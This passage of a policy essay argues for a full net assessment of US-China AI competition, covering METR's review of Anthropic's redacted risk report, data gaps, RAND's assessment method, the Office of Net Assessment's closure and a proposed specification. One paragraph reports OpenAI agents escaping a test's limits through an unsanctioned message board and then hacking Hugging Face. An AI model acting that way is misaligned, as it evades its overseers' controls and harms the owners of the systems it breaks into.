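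Hudson couldn't have known what was in the secret record, because most of ONA's assessments remain classified. The office had also held a summer study on AI in 2016. The study was probably much narrower than what he wanted, but it shows that "no assessment exists" was too strong a claim for an outsider to make.

His complaint also seems to hold for public government work in late 2026. CAISI compares American and Chinese models carefully, but it measures only one technology's performance, which is closer to a net technical assessment. The threat assessments leave out the American side. Matthew Wein, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, told The Cipher Brief in 2026 that a strategy would help show where the government thinks the country has an edge. This suggests people outside government still can't find a clear official view of where that edge lies.

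Private researchers have done more. *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2023), by SCSP, a private American policy group, compares the two innovation systems in about ten pages and then sets out a strategy for the United States. CSIS's *Tech Edge* criticises studies that count patents or models at one moment, and looks for the underlying causes of technological leadership in both countries. Cheung's *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (2025) examines how the Chinese state mobilises research, which most of the nine entries lack, but it concentrates on China. Hudson's description of the subject as unexamined is therefore out of date, even if the government has not published the assessment he asked for.

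### The case for partial studies

It is somewhat unfair to fail a study against a standard it was not written to meet. Congress asked the commission for recommendations, a bank's clients want to know about risks to their business, and evaluating the American armed forces is not an intelligence agency's job. Remler explains why he avoids rankings. The verdicts show what a reader still needs after finishing each study, and a study with several failures may be excellent for its own purpose.

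Some of the gaps are excusable because the studies rely on open sources. Remler thinks only people with access to secrets can fully assess how the Chinese armed forces use AI, and much the same is probably true of disputes inside Chinese ministries. But analysts don't need secrets to choose a crisis, write down what each government wants from it and work out what a lead in AI would change. ONA's 1992 assessment of new military technology used very little classified information. The lack of good scenarios therefore probably has more to do with what the studies were meant to produce than with secrecy.

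Several partial studies can also together cover much of what a full one would. For each test except organisations and scenarios, at least one entry in the sample passes. A reader could combine the long electricity series from JPMorganChase, the research trends from ASPI, the security tests from Remler and the analysis of cheap drones from RAND. Specialists wrote each of these studies, and each may well be better than the matching chapter of a single large assessment.

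JPMorganChase and Remler both rely on CAISI's tests of Chinese models, so a mistake by CAISI would affect both, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The bank asks who is ahead, while Remler asks what is dangerous. Someone still has to reconcile their findings and decide how much each matters in a particular conflict, a problem Bracken also saw in large organisations.

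## What a full net assessment of AI would need

Anyone who tried to combine those partial studies would soon run short of data. In the 1970s the Pentagon had the figures for American forces, though the armed services gave them to ONA reluctantly. Private companies hold most of the equivalent data on American AI and can usually refuse to share it. Chinese developers have even less reason to help an American assessor.

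### What American companies keep private

An assessor would want to know what each leading developer's unreleased models can do, how it divides its compute, how well it protects its model weights from theft, and how fast its research is moving. The division of compute could change the balance substantially. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 percent of the world's new AI compute and China has 10 percent, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Few companies publish how much of their compute they use to serve customers, but as a hypothetical example, the share could be 70 percent for American companies and 40 percent for Chinese ones. The United States would then have 21.6 percent of the world's new compute available for research and training and China would have 6 percent, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

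METR's study of Anthropic is the best test so far of how much an outsider can learn about an AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes the compute used in each part of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and, according to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for it.

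METR could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing parts. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

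Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, probably the part a net assessor would most want to see. A doubled pace of American research would affect the balance with China very differently depending on its cause. If research is speeding up mainly because companies have more chips for experiments, China's chip shortage will put it further behind. If the speed-up comes mainly from methods that a rival could copy or rediscover, China will get much of the benefit after a delay.

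Anthropic says it made the redactions because the details could help other developers, which is a fair reason, since some of those developers are Chinese. But a company's public summary can give a different impression from its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

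METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but readers would not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to that threshold.

The number of redactions in a report can understate how much information is missing from it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see.

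Members of Parliament have had less success than METR. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November 2026. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the full report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee. That seems right in principle, although every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress use a subpoena instead.

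Evaluators now have better terms. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers get company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. However, Anthropic still says it can't share compute and training details with the public, and a net assessor needs both.

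A company can also withdraw voluntary access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. Yet in a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), the Foreign Office said the AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release. Both accounts can be true if companies give the institute most models but are not obliged to give it any.

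Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is more open, giving a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. An assessor could build a picture of the American side if every large developer published the same figures. But the companies would all have to count the same way, and a company is most likely to volunteer numbers that make it look good.

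### What outsiders can't see in China

Unreleased models make China's public lag of three to eight months hard to interpret. If an assessor knows only that each side waits between zero and six months before releasing a model, China could be as much as 14 months behind or 3 months ahead. If American companies disclosed that they wait four months, the range would narrow to between 1 and 12 months behind. If the assessor also learned that Chinese developers wait one month, it would narrow to between 6 and 11 months behind. American disclosure would help a great deal, but the assessor would still need to know how long Chinese developers wait.

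Chip stocks are somewhat easier to estimate. China's usable supply is the sum of legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, minus chips that have failed or sit idle. Customs records cover only the legal imports well. Electricity use provides a check on owners' claims, because a site that draws 100 megawatts can run at most 100,000 chips that need a kilowatt each.

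Military use is the hardest of the three to assess. Chinese procurement notices can show what the armed forces want to buy, but not whether it works. An assessor would learn more from one exercise in which AI-guided drones failed to find their targets than from a long list of contracts, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know about such an exercise.

American law can compel American companies to report, but it does little to get information from Chinese ones. The table lists what seems to be the best way to find each missing fact.

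| Missing fact | Best route | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What unreleased American models can do | A law that makes developers give test results to the government in confidence | Whether the tests bring out everything a model can do |
| How American companies use their compute | Voluntary figures now, then legally required ones in a common format | How to classify work that serves both research and customers |
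| How well they protect their models | Inspections and staged break-ins by government specialists | Whether a foreign state has methods the inspectors lack |
| How fast their research is moving | Evaluators inside several companies, using the same measures | How much of any speed-up AI has caused |
| What unreleased Chinese models can do | Intelligence, with published papers as a check | Probably most of it |
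| How China's armed forces use AI | Intelligence, with procurement notices as a check | How the systems would perform in a war |
| How many working chips China has | Customs records, satellite images and electricity data | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |

### RAND's procedure for a single technology

With better data, an assessor could start from a procedure that RAND has already used on AI. *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) describes a method that RAND designed for the Pentagon's research and engineering office. RAND and its partners ran it 17 times in 18 months, on subjects from quantum science to hypersonic missiles, with one workshop on AI and another on autonomous systems. A traditional net assessment works out, among other things, which technologies might matter in a future conflict, but RAND made the task manageable by choosing the technology first.

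1. Specialists divide the field into between three and twelve technologies that look achievable within 20 years and important to the armed forces. For AI, these might include software that finds security flaws and software that steers swarms of drones.

2. The specialists judge how mature each technology is, how fast it is improving and what could hold it up.

3. Researchers compare countries by searching databases of papers and patents. They count papers among the most-cited 10 percent, patents adjusted for quality, and active organisations, and they measure how densely those organisations collaborate. In quantum science, for example, they found 1,092 Chinese organisations publishing research and 523 American ones.

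4. Officers, strategists, regional experts and technologists meet for a day and work through three scenarios: everyday competition between great powers, pressure on an American partner that stops short of war, and major combat. In each one they propose specific uses for the technologies.

5. Participants score every proposed use from 0 to 5 for military advantage and again for how soon forces could have it. On the first scale, 0 means irrelevant and 5 means that it would fundamentally change how the US military operates. On the second, 0 means physically impossible and 5 means ready within one or two years. The group then discusses the uses on which it disagreed most and votes again.

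6. The participants consider which technologies would help Red more than Blue. Several weeks later, intelligence agencies review the draft findings in a two-hour video conference and correct them where secret information differs.

The second vote matters because an average can hide disagreement. If four experts all rate a use 3 for advantage, the average is the same as if two rate it 1 and two rate it 5. The first group agrees that the use is moderately helpful, but half of the second group may know about a flaw or an opportunity that the others have missed.

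Schmid and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys that lets users detect an eavesdropper. The research comparison put China clearly ahead, and an indicator scorecard would have recorded only that lead. But participants in the scenarios found little military value in the technology, because it protects a signal from interception but not from degradation, and because forces have good alternatives.

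This procedure would already handle scenarios better than most of the public studies do, and it stops before policy advice, as Marshall wanted. But it has weaknesses that matter more for AI than for other technologies. Papers and patents contain little information about compute or unreleased models. Schmid and colleagues also acknowledge that a study of one field can't compare its technologies with those in another. This limits a study of AI, which is useful largely because it improves other things, such as radar and cyber defence. The scores concern American missions, so Red's point of view comes in only near the end. A better version would have a Red team score the same uses for Chinese missions. If Blue gave cheap drone swarms a 3 and Red gave them a 5, the assessor would have found an asymmetry worth studying.

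The findings also go out of date. Schmid and colleagues recommend checking the inputs regularly and repeating the assessment when necessary. Every few years might be enough for quantum sensors, but an AI assessment could be badly out of date within a year.

### From one technology to the whole rivalry

A full assessment would have to treat companies as players separate from their governments. Nvidia stopped selling the H200 in China while Washington still allowed it, and Anthropic has turned down requests from a friendly government's legislature. In a game with only a Blue team and a Red team, neither could happen unless the referee thought of it. The assessor could add teams for a chip designer, an American developer and a Chinese developer, each with its own budget, investors and aims, and let them refuse what their governments want. The Intelligence Rising games already include companies,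 so designers have an example to work from.

A full net assessment should do more than list each side's allies and suppliers, because losing some of them could stop the whole effort. American chip designers depend on TSMC, which depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The assessment could remove one supplier at a time and work out who would be hurt, how badly and for how long. A year without Taiwanese chips would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones that had already switched to domestic chips. In that case, China's exclusion from the best supply chain would partly protect it, which is hard to see from a table comparing each side's compute.

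Accidents can also change the balance. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by using an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face. In September the science committee of the House of Commons (2026) asked the British AI minister which reporting rules cover such incidents and whether they are adequate. An assessor needs to know the rules too, because a country that requires reports will appear to have more accidents than one that hides them. The July hack could have been much more dangerous if the agents had broken into a Chinese company during a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack, and American officials might not have known what had happened either.

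That risk is one reason to include shared interests, which traditional net assessment leaves to others. The assessor could ask the Blue and Red teams to independently rank the possible outcomes of each scenario. If both teams rank an outcome near the bottom, such as losing control of an AI system or fighting a war by mistake, the two countries might agree to try to avoid it. The assessor would then ask what each side would need to see before it trusted the other to keep the agreement. Most of this is information the assessor wants anyway, such as where the chips are and what they are used for.

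Governments already have places to discuss it. According to the Foreign Office's answer, Britain's prime minister has called for international agreement on four "guardrails" and plans to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20. China belongs to the G20 but not to the G7, whose foreign ministers discussed AI in November. An assessment that ranked only threats would give officials little idea what to ask for at such a meeting.

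### The closure and return of ONA

ONA would once have been the obvious office to do this work. Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over from Marshall in 2015, and the defence secretary at the time wanted the office to pay more attention to near-term threats as well as distant ones. Critics later questioned whether it was still doing its job.

Senator Chuck Grassley was the most persistent critic of the Office of Net Assessment (ONA). On 7 February 2025 he wrote to Pete Hegseth, the new Secretary of Defense, that ONA "has engaged in financial waste" and was not performing its mission. He asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and on its last ten years of contracts. He seems to have suspected that the office had been paying for research without producing many of the comparisons it existed to make. The public can't tell whether he was right, because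 nearly all the assessments are secret.

Hegseth ordered the office's closure on 13 March. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, the memorandum directed that civilian staff move to other Pentagon jobs, military staff return to their services, and contracting officials end all of ONA's contracts. But Hegseth also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan a new version of the office that fitted his priorities. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, also reported that Hegseth intended to rebuild it.

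Cost savings are a poor explanation for the closure. The Independent reports a claim that closing the office would save taxpayers more than \$20 million a year, which is about 0.002% of a Pentagon budget of around \$850 billion. A dispute over the office's usefulness or its choice of subjects seems more likely.

ONA's defenders stressed the value of analysis that isn't tied to any programme's immediate needs. CNAS (2025) credited the office with often contrarian work that had repeatedly changed American strategic thinking. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, argued from Singapore that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities, weaken its understanding of Chinese strategy and make miscalculation more likely. These are reasonable arguments for having such an office, but they don't show what this one had produced recently, which was Grassley's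 narrower question. Secrecy made it harder for ONA to prove its worth to a sceptical senator. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, called the office "often secretive and sometimes opaque".

Hegseth partly reversed the decision. A Washington Post report of 24 October 2025 by Dan Lamothe, Noah Robertson and Ellen Nakashima was headlined "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* cites the report.

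ONA probably still exists in 2026, with less money and less access to the secretary. *Department of Defense Key Officials*, from the Historical Office, Office of the Secretary of War, listed Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in July 2026 and named no director of net assessment among current officials. But the list covers senior posts and isn't comprehensive, so a downgraded office could continue without a director senior enough to appear there. There is no public sign that ONA has completed an assessment since its return, though a completed assessment might not leave one.

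### Other possible homes

Senators Michael Bennet, Mark Warner and Ben Sasse introduced a bill in 2022 to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would compare the United States with its rivals in important technologies. Bennet and Warner introduced another with Todd Young in 2023. The office would combine intelligence with commercial data and draw staff from several agencies, which suits AI better than a purely military office. Its weakness is that its main customers would include officials who want to justify a subsidy or an export control. The bill's sponsors would need to keep the office away from those decisions, as Marshall did with ONA.

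Congress has also used the annual defence authorisation acts to create bodies for this kind of work. One act set up NSCAI, which has since closed. The act for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee to study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading. Its members are senior enough to get information from the armed services, but they are busy and also have to make policy, so they are better placed to use a net assessment than to write one.

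Britain's Ministry of Defence announced its own net assessment office in 2021, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge. It also does war-gaming and "red teaming", in which staff look for faults in their own side's plans. Red teaming is a good idea for AI, where Blue's weaknesses include badly protected models and slow adoption by the armed forces. Britain also has the AI Security Institute, which knows more about frontier models than most governments do. To assess AI, Britain would still depend on the United States for much of the intelligence on China, and on American companies for access to their models, which they can refuse.

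Australia adopted net assessment in its 2023 Defence Strategic Review as a basis for planning its forces. The method suits a middle-sized country that has to decide what it could do in a conflict between larger ones. Australia's experience is less relevant to AI, because a planner who starts from what the armed forces should buy will tend to leave out companies and the civilian economy.

None of these bodies would be sufficient on its own. The best arrangement would probably be a small office outside the Pentagon, with a legal right to see company data and intelligence, no say over policy, and a director whose term outlasts an administration. What remains of ONA could write the military scenarios. A research institute outside government could maintain a public version of the assessment for readers to compare with whatever the office released.

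### Would it feed the race?

One objection is that a full net assessment would make the rivalry worse. Analysts paid to study a competition will find one, and the other side will read their work as evidence of hostile intentions. The method also assumes that states compete, which adds to the danger.

The RAND race game described earlier illustrates how an assessment could cause harm. With a 30 percent chance of winning for a country that holds back alone, and a shared loss of 10 from acceleration, racing is worthwhile only if being first is worth at least 50 more than being second. If the true difference is 40, both countries are better off keeping to a slower pace, and neither would gain by breaking away. But if an assessor tells both governments that the difference is 80, each will expect to gain by accelerating, and they will end up in a race that a correct estimate would have prevented.

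The best reply, which comes from the same example, is that governments already hold beliefs about the value of being first, and without a careful assessment they will take those beliefs from company executives, scorecards and studies of the rival alone. An assessor who found that models are easy to copy, or that the economy absorbs them slowly, would lower the estimated value of being first. Marshall began by asking whether the United States had a problem at all, and an assessment may conclude that it does not.

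That reply works only if the assessor is free to find that the danger is small, and an office whose budget depends on having a rival has a reason not to. Two rules would help. The assessor should write down in advance what evidence would show that China was not racing, such as China using most of its new chips to serve businesses. And someone with no stake in the rivalry should draft the part on shared interests. Even with these rules, the word "competition" on the cover will have some effect on readers in Beijing and Washington. That is a real harm, but probably a smaller one than letting both governments guess.

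### Could anyone correct a secret assessment?

Most of the data needed for a good assessment are secret, so the public might have to take the result on trust. ONA, for example, lacked the independent figures it needed to catch the CIA's overestimate of Soviet spending growth. An AI office that relied on one evaluator's reading of one company's data could make a similar error, and outsiders couldn't detect it.

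METR's experience suggests that secret work is easier to correct than this implies. METR was able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report and tell readers where it thought the public wording fell short. A government office could give a second team the same access to its own work and let that team publish a verdict but not the secrets. The office could also publish its questions, its confidence in each answer, a list of the types of evidence it withheld, and forecasts for specific dates. Readers can check a forecast of Chinese chip output in 2028 without knowing which satellite or informant it relied on.

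Many AI secrets lose their value sooner than submarine secrets. A submarine can stay in service for thirty years, but the details of how a company trained a model in 2026 may be worth little to a competitor by 2029. The office could therefore release most company data after about three years, unless it gave a specific reason not to. Intelligence sources would need longer protection. Releasing the data would be only a partial remedy, because some errors would survive until then and officials might already have acted on them.

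### A one-page specification

The specification below covers one yearly assessment. The scenarios and dates are proposals, and a different assessor might well choose others.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Main questions | For each scenario: does the United States have a problem, how big is it, is it getting worse, and why? The assessor answers the same questions for China. |
| Further questions | Which advantages would survive the other side's likely reply? Which outcomes do both governments want to avoid? What evidence would overturn the main finding? |
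| American data | Unreleased models, compute by use, security tests and pace of research at each large developer, and actual use of AI by the armed forces and major industries |
| Chinese data | The same list, with a range for each figure and a note on whether it comes from public records, intelligence or inference |
| Other data | Supplies from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, rented data centres in third countries, and reported accidents in both countries |
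| Scenario 1 | A blockade of Taiwan in 2029, played with American models 3 and then 12 months ahead. Beijing wants political concessions, and Washington wants to reopen the sea lanes without a wider war. |
| Scenario 2 | An American company's AI agents damage Chinese infrastructure by accident during a crisis. Both governments want to avoid looking weak and to avoid a war. |
| Scenario 3 | China steals the weights of the best American model. Beijing wants to use it before it is out of date, and Washington wants to limit the damage. |
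| Scenario 4 | AI investment collapses in 2028. American companies want to survive, and Beijing wants to buy foreign customers and talent cheaply. |
| Scenario 5 | The two governments negotiate a slower pace. Each wants proof that the other is complying while revealing as little as possible itself. |
| Players | Teams for both governments, at least one developer from each country, a chip supplier and an ally |
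| Output | A diagnosis with no recommendations, a public version, a secret annex and a review by a second team with the same access |
| Updates | Model comparisons every three months, chips and electricity every six, and organisations and scenarios every year. A major theft, accident, breakthrough or change in export rules triggers an early revision. |
| Scoring | Each yearly edition begins with the previous edition's forecasts and what happened. |
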